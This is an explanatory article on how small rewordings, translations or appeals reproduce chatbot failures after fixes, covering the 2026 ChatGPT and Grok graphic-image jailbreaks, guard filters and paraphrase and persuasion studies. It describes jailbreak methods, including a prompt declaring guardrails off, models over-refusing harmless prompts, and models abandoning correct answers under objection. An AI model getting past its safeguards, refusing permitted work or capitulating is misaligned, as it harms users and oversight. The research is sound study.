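# How small rewordings reproduce the same failure in a deployed chatbot

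## What counts as the same failure, and what an outside user can see

A deployed chatbot is a language model that a company has built into a product, together with the software that prepares the model's input and checks its output. After the company trains the model to refuse a certain request, or corrects an answer that customers complained about, a new wording, a translation or a stray space can bring the old failure back. A system is brittle if its decision changes under meaning-preserving changes to the input, those after which a competent reader would still take the request to be the same. Anyone with a chat window can look for brittleness, but explaining it is much harder because users can't see most of the system that produces an answer.

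Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 30 days. A customer asks its chatbot about headphones bought 45 days ago, and the chatbot promises a full refund. Staff notice and apply a fix. A week later, another customer asks the same question in slightly different words and gets the same false promise. The fix may have only partly repaired the original fault, or a second fault may happen to produce the same promise.

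### From the customer's message to the answer

A chatbot commonly has four parts between the user's message and the answer: a prompt filter, a chat template, the model and an output filter. Small products may lack one or both filters.

The prompt filter determines whether a message reaches the model. It can be a list of forbidden words or a guard model, a separate model that scores prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), the guard model writes a short assessment of the prompt, and a fixed program reduces it to a label of safe, unsafe or controversial. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on those models cover memory, files and web search results as well as the message, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

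A message that passes goes into the chat template, which joins the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens and adds special tokens to mark who is speaking. Tokens are the units of text that language models process, often a word or part of one and sometimes a single character. Template formats vary, even between models fine-tuned from the same base model, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The shop's instructions, including its returns policy, would normally be in the same sequence as the customer's question.

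The model then extends the sequence one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero the software takes the most probable token; at higher settings it takes less probable ones more often, which is why one prompt can draw different answers. A refusal, a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked, comes out of this same process. Training has made that response probable for prompts of a certain sort, but it has not removed the underlying knowledge. "You're just changing the way it expresses things," as the computer scientist Sameer Singh put it in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*

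The output filter checks the answer before the customer reads it. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes one guard program that checks every request to the model and every answer from it. If an answer breaks a rule, the program can either return a fixed text or get a corrected version from the model and check that too.

Image generators follow much the same order. In April 2026, shortly before the ChatGPT image failures of May, OpenAI described checks on both the request and the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a later version, reports a test with prompts written to provoke violations. With one of the two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that would have got through.

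Stricter filters tend to refuse more harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a prompt filter in front of a small open model. The share of harmful prompts that the system answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but the share of harmless prompts that it refused rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A less strict setup, which also reviewed the answers to some of the prompts, answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of harmless ones. Filters of this type compare a score with a threshold, so a trivial edit could change whether a prompt that scores close to the threshold is blocked.

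### What the chat window shows

The customer's words can influence all of these parts, but the customer controls none of them and sees only the final output.

To an outside user, a refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look identical. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025), a study of safety layers for assistants that handle health-related questions, counts a prompt as blocked whichever layer stopped it. It reports 11 blocks out of 50 malicious prompts with strict written instructions to the model, 26 with a rule-based input filter, and 50 with a second model that judged finished answers. These mechanisms are very different, but a user would have seen only that more prompts were blocked.

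Developers who build on someone else's model see more than their customers do. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one signal for a blocked prompt and another for a filtered answer. The developer decides what the customer sees, which could be the same apology in both cases. According to the same documentation, if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only trace is an error message in the data the developer receives. A customer who was refused yesterday and gets an answer today might credit a change of wording when the filter had stopped working.

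Other hidden conditions can have the same effect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, the company can refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people who type the same prompt may get different responses. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test in which the system could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional. He said that the switch applies message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A rewording can therefore change which model answers. When a check moves a conversation to another model, Anthropic displays a notice without the user having to ask, and labels the reply with that model's name.

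The customer has what researchers call black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), code, filters or logs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum an auditor needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, on inputs the auditor chooses, and anyone can easily repeat the test. But it reveals little about causes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a black-box tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Such a tester can show that a failure exists but cannot guarantee, from a finite number of queries, that there are none. Asking the chatbot why it promised the refund does not help either, because the explanations that language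 models generate for their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

### Four ways of trying again

A customer checking whether the refund fault remains can send the old question again, reword it, translate it, or change its spacing or punctuation. Each of these changes something different, though people often lump them together as "trying it a few times".

| What the customer does | Message sent |
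|---|---|
| Original question | Can I get a refund on my sale headphones after 45 days? |
| Sends it again | Can I get a refund on my sale headphones after 45 days? |
| Rewords it | I bought these headphones in the sale 45 days ago. Will you still give me my money back? |
| Translates it | ¿Me devolverían el dinero de unos auriculares rebajados que compré hace 45 días? |
| Changes the spacing | Can I get a refund on my sale head phones after 45 days? |
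| Changes the punctuation | Can I get a refund on my sale headphones after 45 days |

The last four messages are variants, meaning prompts that ask for the same thing as another prompt but differ slightly in wording, language, spacing or punctuation. The resent message has identical text, so it is not a variant, and any difference in its answer must come from sampling randomness or one of the hidden conditions above.

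That difference can be large. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the software's random choices). The judge (the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure) was another language model, which sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict over the 20 runs.

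Those figures combine four temperatures, but a single product may well use only one. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests changed verdict over five runs. Even at zero, where the software makes no random choice, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes the changes at zero to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge, which alone explained at least 9 of one model's 81 changes. Requests that touched on copyright were by far the least stable, and the 15 about self-harm were the most stable. The rates may not carry over to the much larger models in current products, but those models still need to be checked for this effect.

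Suppose the shop's assistant makes its false promise one time in five, whatever the wording. A customer who asks a question, then rewords it and asks again, has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of getting the right answer first and the false promise second. That customer will naturally blame the rewording, though it had no effect. Repeated attempts mislead in a similar way, because at least one failure becomes more likely as attempts increase. The attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N) measures that likelihood.

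Rewording keeps the language but replaces many of the tokens, including any that a word list would catch. Someone also has to check that the meaning stays the same. A version that asked about "sending the headphones back" would be a different request, because a shop may exchange goods that it will not refund. Translation replaces nearly every token and can also change which checks the software runs. The guard program in *PLLuM*, for example, detects the language of a text and sends Polish, English and mixed text to the corresponding checks. A human reader is most likely to miss a change of spacing, yet "headphones" and "head phones" can reach the model as different tokens. A tester who translates a prompt, tidies its punctuation and sends it once cannot tell which of these changes mattered.

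### One failure path or two

A failure path is the series of steps inside a system that leads from an input to a particular failure. When the original question and the reworded one both lead to a false promise, there are three grades of evidence that they took the same path.

The lowest standard for calling two failures the same is that both prompts give the same kind of bad output. This standard is weak because different causes can produce the same output. Suppose a shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that returns are accepted for 60 days. The shop may have left an outdated returns page with that limit among the assistant's source documents. The assistant may instead have had the correct policy in its input and still given an agreeable answer, or an output filter that normally catches false promises may have been down at the time.

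A repair gives stronger evidence of a shared cause. If staff correct only the outdated page and find over repeated attempts that both prompts now get the right answer, both failures probably depended on that page. The repair has to be narrow, because a filter that blocked every message containing the word "refund" would stop both failures whatever their cause. In a close parallel from software security, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models look for flaws in the programs that run code on web pages. OpenAI found that the public grading tool could not accurately trace a flaw to its source files, and added a check of whether repairing those files stopped the demonstration of the flaw from working. This method gives less clear results for trained behaviour, because there is no single file to repair and retraining a model on a few bad answers can change much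 of its other behaviour.

The third grade comes from measurements inside the model. A developer can record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt, and compare them for the two questions. Two questions about headphones will share some activity because of their topic, so a match is most convincing when the developer can also alter the matching pattern and see both answers change. This requires white-box access, or full access to the system's internals. Casper and colleagues describe the methods as imperfect and still under development.

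Outsiders normally have only the first grade. Even when a company announces a fix and both prompts stop failing, they rarely know what the company changed or how broad the change was, so they may only seem to have the second grade. Casper and colleagues warn that training on known bad examples can leave the underlying problem in place, and that a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the flaw.

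### Mismatched generalisation

A model that answers a reworded request in detail has evidently understood it, so something else must explain why it didn't refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes mismatched generalisation as one explanation. The first and longest stage of a model's training covers text in many languages, styles and formats. Safety training comes later, uses much less data and covers fewer kinds of input. As a result, the model can follow some requests that it has not learned to refuse reliably. The paper also names a second cause, competing objectives, in which training for helpfulness conflicts with training for safety.

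Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that larger models and more data alone would not close the gap, because each new ability brings new kinds of input that the safety examples may not cover. They suggested that a system may need "safety-capability parity", with safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. The same reasoning applies to guard models, because a guard cannot flag an input it cannot interpret.

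This remains a hypothesis. The researchers who proposed it had only outside access to closed models and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood and mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to the hypothesis, taking the view that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns it contains. The gap can also vary in size. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra on a test in which half the prompts came from a source that supplied none of the training data, which suggests that safety training can generalise well beyond its own examples.

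The hypothesis predicts that failures become more common as a variant moves away from the safety examples, so a translation into a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, should cause more trouble than a light rewording in English. Evidence against it would be that near and distant variants fail equally often, or that failures turn up just as often when the tester resends the original. The refund assistant fits only by analogy, because a false promise about headphones need not involve safety training. The shop's staff may have tested their correction only on the English sentence that the first customer typed.

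## Reports from deployed chatbots: the ChatGPT and Grok image failures of 2026

In early May 2026, a joke prompt that made ChatGPT draw uncanny pictures was going round online. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI products for weaknesses, found that changing a word or two in the prompt led to graphic images of killing, torture and sexual abuse. OpenAI later added safeguards, but Mindgard got such images again with further small changes. This real case follows the same sequence as the refund example, with a much worse failure.

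### May to July 2026

Mindgard reported the fault to OpenAI in May. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that Mindgard had apparently received no response by the time it published its findings in June. According to IBTimes UK, the BBC reviewed images that month that ChatGPT had produced while running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. OpenAI told the BBC that it had added safeguards to block this type of prompt. Researchers then found that more small changes still got past the new restrictions, according to Nairametrics, citing the BBC. By 19 June, TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) had described the researchers as stuck in a "cat-and-mouse game".

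On 11 June, Mindgard found the same fault in Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXAI. It wrote to the company's safety address the next day, received an automated response, and published *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* on 14 July. The post reports that the prompt and its variations work on "a variety of other models", though it names only Grok. It also reports that a minor variation of the prompt brought the behaviour back in a follow-up audit of ChatGPT. The post gives no date for that audit, so it is unclear which of OpenAI's safeguards were in place at the time.

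ChatGPT's pictures looked like leaked crime-scene photographs, while Grok's looked more like stills from horror films or posed studio nudes. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, suggested to the news site Axios that the models' training material might explain the difference. When one prompt works on two companies' products, it hints at a general weakness in how companies build such systems. But this is only the lowest grade of evidence for a shared failure path, especially when the outputs differ somewhat, as they did here.

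What counts as a failure is also less obvious for Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* points out that SpaceXAI's terms of service warn users that suggestive or coarse input may lead to sexual or violent responses. A judge applying those terms might pass some images that would fail under OpenAI's policy.

### What the prompt asked for

Accounts differ on how harmless the prompt was. The BBC heard that it looked harmless and named no subject, and IBTimes UK reported that Garraghan was most worried that it did not specify the content of the pictures. Mindgard's July post agrees that the company never asked for violence or sex, but adds that the prompt said the model's guardrails were off and it could generate without restriction. Malwarebytes' account is closer to Mindgard's, since it also describes an attempt to get the model to ignore its safeguards.

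Mindgard tried several versions of the prompt, so the accounts may describe different ones. If they all describe the same one, "harmless" is too generous, because telling an image generator to forget its limits strongly suggests what kind of picture the user wants, even without naming a subject.

A joke prompt and a prompt that declares all restrictions lifted are different requests, even if only a word or two separates them, and a well-built system ought to treat them differently. The events before the repair are therefore weak evidence of brittleness. Better evidence comes from after the repair, when OpenAI's safeguards reportedly blocked one version of the altered prompt but let through another meant to produce the same result. The post does not show the blocked and successful versions side by side, however, so readers have to rely on Mindgard's judgement that the variation was minor.

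### Did OpenAI only add a simple classifier?

Some variants still worked after the repair, so Mindgard concluded that OpenAI seemed to have "slapped a pretty simple classifier on it" and left the model's underlying tendency alone. A classifier here is a program that sorts requests or pictures into allowed and forbidden.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published about two weeks before Mindgard's audit, describes a more elaborate system. Classifiers screen each request, and a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks everything that goes into the generator as well as the finished picture. OpenAI also trained the slower "thinking" mode to turn hostile requests into harmless pictures. These safeguards were in place before the BBC contacted OpenAI, so Mindgard's phrase can describe at most what OpenAI added in June.

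The check on the finished picture makes the case harder to explain by wording alone. A new phrase might get past a filter that reads prompts, and it might also produce a somewhat different picture, but an image of a mutilated body is forbidden whatever words produced it. If the layers were running as OpenAI described them, every graphic image that reached Mindgard had also passed a check of the image itself. In OpenAI's own tests with hostile prompts, the layers together missed between 4% and 13% of the forbidden images, depending on the mode. At that rate, a tester who keeps trying might get through again after a repair even if the new wording made no difference.

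The surviving variants show little more than that the repair was incomplete. A crude word filter would let them through, as would a sophisticated guard model that scored the new wording just under its threshold, or retraining that fixed only the reported prompt and prompts very similar to it. The filter might also have been out of service that day.

Mindgard could have ruled out some of these possibilities from the outside by sending the blocked prompt and a variant, say, 50 times each after the repair, but the July post includes no such counts. If the blocked prompt had produced no graphic images and the variant had produced 30, that would have shown that the repair depended on wording. One or two from each would have pointed to ordinary misses. Neither result would show whether the classifier was simple, because a complicated one can also depend too heavily on wording.

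OpenAI's reported statements are mixed evidence on whether its fix was narrow. Nairametrics paraphrases OpenAI as describing a safeguard against "this specific type of prompt", which sounds like a narrow block and favours Mindgard's reading. But Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* reports that OpenAI was also working on a change to how ChatGPT itself responds to prompts of this kind, which would go beyond a filter. The article describes that change as work in progress, and Mindgard may have run its follow-up audit before it was finished.

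The other half of Mindgard's claim, that the model could still make such pictures, is better supported, because the model did make them. Telling whether it had become less likely to do so would require comparing how often it made them before and after the repair.

Outsiders cannot easily go back and check, because OpenAI has replaced the image model twice, first with Images 2.5 and then with Images 2.6, whose system card is now listed on the company's *Deployment safety* page. The Images 2.5 card describes a language model performing the opening check on requests, while the April card referred to "safety classifiers". This could reflect a change in the part of the system that Mindgard criticised, or just a change in wording. OpenAI does not link it to the incident or say whether its test prompts included Mindgard's variants.

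### Other repairs that a rewording undid

A case from January 2026 is easier to follow because the wordings are public and harmless. Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. The Guardian found that the summaries for two questions about the normal range for liver tests listed many numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A reader with an abnormal result might have concluded that they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for those questions.

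The Guardian then searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", and both searches still produced a summary. LFT is the usual abbreviation for liver function test, and "reference range" is the medical term for the normal range, so a competent reader would take these as the same question. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, raised the same problem, and Android Authority says the searches returned the same incorrect summaries. However, TechBriefly (2026) reports that the technology site TechCrunch tried the variants several hours after the Guardian published its story and got no summaries. Two days after publication, Gizmodo found that the two original questions returned only excerpts from ordinary web pages.

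The inference about a narrow repair is stronger here than in the ChatGPT case. Anyone can see whether a summary appears, whereas deciding whether a picture is too graphic takes judgment. The summaries disappeared for the exact questions the newspaper had raised, but remained for close equivalents until the newspaper printed those. We would expect this pattern if Google was switching summaries off query by query, but it isn't conclusive. Google's spokesperson spoke of "broad improvements", and a broader change that took effect a few hours later would look much the same from outside. But if Google was only withholding the summaries, whatever had produced the bad ones was still in place for any wording that nobody had reported.

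AI Overviews is a search feature and not strictly a chatbot, so the nearest chatbot parallel is an earlier episode with ChatGPT. In February 2026 Mindgard described a different way of getting sexual images, including some with the faces of public figures. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Malwarebytes, Mindgard adjusted the same prompt and kept getting images that should have been blocked. Two repairs to one product therefore failed in a similar way within a few months, which is stronger evidence than one failure. Both reports come from the same company, though, and neither includes a count of attempts.

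A Guardian test of Gemini, Google's chatbot, is not a clean example of brittleness. In October 2026 the Guardian asked Gemini to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. Gemini declined, saying that it could not alter real people's appearance without their consent. The reporters then asked for a broader change to her appearance, and it produced a picture of her without the hijab, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). The result could fairly be called inconsistent, since Gemini had just refused to produce that outcome. But the second request was not a rewording of the first, and Google had not announced any repair beforehand.

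### How often does it happen?

When Axios tried Mindgard's prompt on Grok, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard had shared a video showing the prompt still working that weekend, and it told Axios that repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited content. Both accounts can be right, because if the prompt worked one time in twenty, ten refusals in a row would be more likely than not. SpaceXAI's checks may also have been stricter for the reporters' account or on the day they tried.

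Mindgard's answer is reasonable, but without a success rate, no number of refusals could count against it. A prompt that works one time in three reveals a serious fault in a consumer product. If it works one time in 300, the fault is still there, but an ordinary user is unlikely to run into it, and a company might reasonably fix other things first. Neither Mindgard's July post nor the Axios story gives the number of attempts before a success.

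Reuters did better when it tested whether Grok would produce sexualised images, because it counted how often Grok did so. In the first batch, Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In a second batch, five days after Reuters first asked for comment, it produced them for 29 of 43 (67%). Reuters could not determine whether changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness explained the lower rate. Randomness could explain it, since a standard comparison of the two proportions gives about a one in ten chance of a gap at least this large when nothing has changed. If a company had announced a fix between the two batches, the fall alone would not have shown that the fix had any effect.

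Reuters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This is useful evidence that Grok was more permissive on those requests, but a refusal rate applies only to the prompts tested. Mindgard's images showed that ChatGPT's safeguards could also fail.

Mindgard's report shows that ChatGPT could produce these images and that people with only black-box access found a way to get them. The BBC saw examples, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards. The report can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails this way, because people who look for failures publish the attempts that worked and seldom mention the ones that didn't. Collecting more such reports wouldn't solve this, since they are all selected in the same way.

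Mindgard also sells independent testing. Its July post opens by inviting companies with an AI product to get in touch, and one of its "key takeaways" is that organisations need such testing. The pictures are real, but Mindgard's commercial interest is a reason for more caution about the parts of the post that nobody else can check, such as the claim that the variation was minor and the guess about OpenAI's classifier. OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing its protections as thorough, and it also relies on its own measurements.

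*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports universal jailbreaks "in every system we tested". The institute is a government body with no product to sell, and the report draws on two years of tests covering more than 30 models. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to act against its safeguards, and the institute calls one universal if it works across a range of harmful requests. Specialists did this work, sometimes over long periods, so the finding does not show that changing a word or two would defeat any of those systems.

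If skilled testers can get past every system they try, a report that someone got past ChatGPT is weak evidence of how it compares with its competitors. The effort needed is more informative. The institute found that, for two models released six months apart, expert testers needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. Safeguards also varied greatly between companies and types of request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a later comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise found that the cost of defeating four leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Mindgard's post doesn't give the hours or number of attempts needed for ChatGPT or Grok, so its two cases can't be compared in this way.

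## Experiments that reword a request

Incident reports like Mindgard's leave out the attempts that failed. In an experiment, researchers choose the wordings in advance and record every response, so they can measure how often a new wording changes the answer. They can also resend the original text to see how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. Most of these experiments test the model directly, without the filters and company instructions of a deployed chatbot, so a chatbot built on the same model may fail more or less often.

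### Plain paraphrases

In models from 2023 and 2024, a plain paraphrase could often undo a refusal. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues prepared about 1,000 paraphrases of each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark (*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, 2025). GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one paraphrase for 41% of the requests, and GPT-3.5 did so for 66%. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers. A paraphrase counted only if it drew a harmful answer in at least three of four tries, which excludes most results caused by chance in sampling.

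The researchers also tried natural-sounding questions that were related to the original request but weren't strict paraphrases. The rates rose to 82% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-3.5. These higher rates are weaker evidence of brittleness, because some of the questions may have asked for something slightly different. They are still relevant to the question in the paper's title, because a model that had learned to avoid a harmful subject should refuse related questions too.

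All four figures are attack success rates at about 1,000 attempts, and hardly any user rewords a question 1,000 times. A further test, with the temperature set to zero for the paraphrases, better indicates how rare successful paraphrases were.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered harmfully in the original wording, sent once | 0% | 29% |
| Requests answered harmfully at least once when resent 100 times | 3% | 40% |
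| Requests with at least 1 failure in 1,000 paraphrases | 67% | 92% |
| Requests with at least 10 failures in 1,000 paraphrases | 38% | 84% |
| Requests with at least 100 failures in 1,000 paraphrases | 6% | 69% |
| Average share of paraphrases that failed | 2.2% | 26% |

For GPT-4o, the wording itself made a difference. The 67% and the 3% aren't directly comparable, because each request had 1,000 paraphrases but only 100 copies of the original. But 38 of the 100 requests failed on at least 10 of their 1,000 paraphrases, and such a request has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in a random 100 of them. So with only 100 paraphrases each, roughly 25 or more requests would have failed at least once, compared with 3 for 100 copies of the original. The comparison is still rough, because the researchers used a higher temperature when they repeated the originals.

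Even so, GPT-4o withstood almost 98% of the paraphrases, so someone who reworded a refused request once would very probably have been refused again. GPT-3.5, by contrast, gave harmful answers to 29% of the original requests. Its high rates mostly reflect generally weak refusals, which paraphrasing only made easier to see.

Addepalli and colleagues suspect that companies had trained the more robust models on the benchmark's published requests. If so, GPT-4o's perfect score on those requests is like the test in the refund example, where the shop's staff checked their correction only on the first customer's sentence.

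Newer models do better on average. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving rewording did not make the frontier models tested systematically more likely to comply with harmful requests. Each type of rewording had a small effect, mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and the clear effects usually made the models safer.

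Some requests that a model had handled safely in the original wording still drew an unsafe answer in at least one other wording, and the paper reports that randomness alone caused no flips. The same rewordings also turned answers to harmless prompts into refusals at comparable rates, and for two of the models this happened more often than the unsafe flips. The comparison is loose because the harmful and harmless prompts were not matched item by item. Even so, an overall refusal rate can stay flat while individual decisions change in both directions, so a company that tracked only that rate could miss the changes.

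### Adding an appeal

People who reword a refused request often add an appeal, such as praise or a claim that an expert approves. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of appeal that psychologists have long studied in people, using 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. It complied in 33% of conversations without an appeal and 72% of those with one.

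In the insult test, six of the seven control prompts added text to the bare request. The researchers wrote them to resemble the versions with the appeal, so that extra length or chattiness could not explain the difference in compliance. In one pair, the control said that a man with no knowledge of AI had promised the model would help, and the other version said that a famous AI developer had promised this. The model complied 32% of the time with the first and 72% with the second.

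All seven controls asked for the same insult, but compliance ranged from 2% to 90% depending on the control. None contained the appeal under test, though six surrounded the request with other sentences, including assurances that the user would not mind. For this model and this trivial request, the surrounding text affected compliance at least as much as the appeals did.

The 2026 version, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues), tested the newer models GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. It also used a harder request, always for help making one of six regulated substances. There were 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, appeal and prompt type, 126,000 in total. The models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the prompts containing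 an appeal. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and appeal, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

A language model judged the responses on a three-level scale, because newer models often give only part of an answer. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the model's scores correlated well with those of two human raters who checked a sample of 70 conversations. Partial answers counted as compliance, so the 51.3% compliance rate is higher than the share of conversations that ended with usable instructions.

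The researchers used a pilot to pick substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. That choice makes sense, since an appeal cannot raise a rate already at 100% and may not measurably raise one at zero. But it means that 35.3% is not the rate at which these models help with drug synthesis in general, and that the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests, where any change to the prompt can have the most effect.

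Compliance in the controls varied here too, from 19% to 57% when averaged over the same models and substances. That gap is more than twice the average effect of the appeals. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the seven appeals, because the effects depended heavily on each one's wording.

The smaller effect in 2026 (16 points, down from 39) suggests that newer models resist better, but the harder request may account for some of the difference. The clearest sign of change is that compliance "plummets" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, as Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan, so the researchers had to make the appeals subtler. The experiments used only English.

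### Small effects, and a few that averages hide

An added sentence can also make a model refuse more. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, then repeated them with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a national supreme court. Many prompting guides recommend stating one's role this way. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero on their own machine, so no provider's filter could interfere, and used a language model and a list of keywords to identify refusals.

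Adding the supreme court sentence raised Llama's refusal rate from 7.3% to 13.2%, Gemma's from 10.7% to 21.8% and Apertus's from 5.6% to 12.2%. Qwen hardly ever refused, and its rate barely changed. The sentence had a much larger effect on Llama in a test on extracts from real Swiss court judgments, where Llama refused 19% of the English extracts without the sentence and 69% with it.

To check that the claim mattered and not its exact wording, the researchers paraphrased the opening sentences and tried the new versions on 200 prompts from the category that drew the most refusals. Llama's results were almost identical, with 11 refusals for the original lawyer sentence and 12 for the paraphrase, and 15 and 16 for the supreme court sentences. Gemma refused 43 prompts with the original supreme court sentence and 34 with the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

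Apertus is the exception. Its refusals rose from 34 to 57 when Kucherenko and colleagues reworded the lawyer sentence, and from 29 to 55 when they reworded the supreme court one. If wording had no effect, gaps that large would turn up less than one time in a hundred. Every paraphrase they report kept refusals well above the level without an opening sentence, so their conclusion that exact phrasing does not significantly affect their results is right about the direction of the effect. But rewording the supreme court sentence nearly doubled Apertus's refusals.

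Llama refused eleven prompts with one sentence and twelve with another, but not necessarily the same prompts. As with the frontier models, changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the totals, and only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would reveal them.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, a larger study of harmless prompts, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that wording had the least influence on refusal of four factors. They gave 16 open models three classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is, and asked them to answer as a person of a particular race, religion, gender or disability would. Each task had nine versions, which combined three phrasings of the question with three rules about the form of the answer. They sent each model about 127,000 prompts and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

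The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the type of person and finally the version of the prompt. This is partly because the models differed so much that any other influence looks small by comparison. On the offensiveness task, one model never refused and another refused 87% of the time.

Some models' refusal rates depended heavily on the version of the prompt. When the prompt left the form of the answer open, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts and Gemma2-9B refused 40%, compared with 17% and 13% overall on that task. Open-ended prompts made up about a third of the total, so they must account for nearly all of these two models' refusals on the task.

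The phrasing of the question independently affected refusals. In the study's regression, which controls for the model, task and type of person, the odds of refusal with one open-ended phrasing were about a fifth of the odds with another. The three phrasings differed much less when the prompt demanded only a label. A tester who tried several phrasings in only one of these formats could therefore have concluded that wording matters or that it doesn't, depending on the format.

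In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) suggest, as a plausible explanation, that a model which recognises a request as harmful will refuse it however the user phrases it. Their experiment tests this only indirectly. They rewrote sets of 32 prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, for example one that cites the model's limited abilities instead of the danger. They computed a signal from the model's internal activity on the rewritten prompts and added it to Gemma-2-9B while the model answered 50 harmful test requests. The model refused almost every time, but the signal itself pushes it towards refusing, so the result is weak evidence about how it would have answered the rewritten prompts without the signal.

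The same study includes one direct comparison between two wordings of a harmful request. The chatbot refused the original, but when the request was reworded to remove any explicit mention of harm, it asked what the user meant. The new version was so vague that a person might well have asked the same question.

### A paraphrase that changed the request

Researchers can also change a request without intending to. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether language models abandon correct answers when users object. They asked eight open models 568 trivia questions and then objected to the answers. Some objections were plain, while others cited an authority, expressed distress or appealed to other people's opinions. Each of these four types had five wordings, intended as paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses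 and agreed with a human on 81% of a sample of 200.

The models abandoned their answer without committing to a new one 0.9% of the time with the original wordings, and 25% to 30% of the time with three of the four new wordings. A quick reader might conclude from these figures that models are extremely sensitive to phrasing.

The original wordings asked the model to reconsider or check its answer, but the three troublesome paraphrases did not. "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" asks for a second look, while "That doesn't sound right to me" only reports the user's opinion. This difference mattered most when the user's objection was emotional or social. When a user said that the model's friends disagreed, for instance, the model might reasonably reply that it had no friends. Depending on the model, between 50% and 99% of the apparent abandonments were replies of this kind, in which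 the model disputed the user's remark but did not withdraw its answer.

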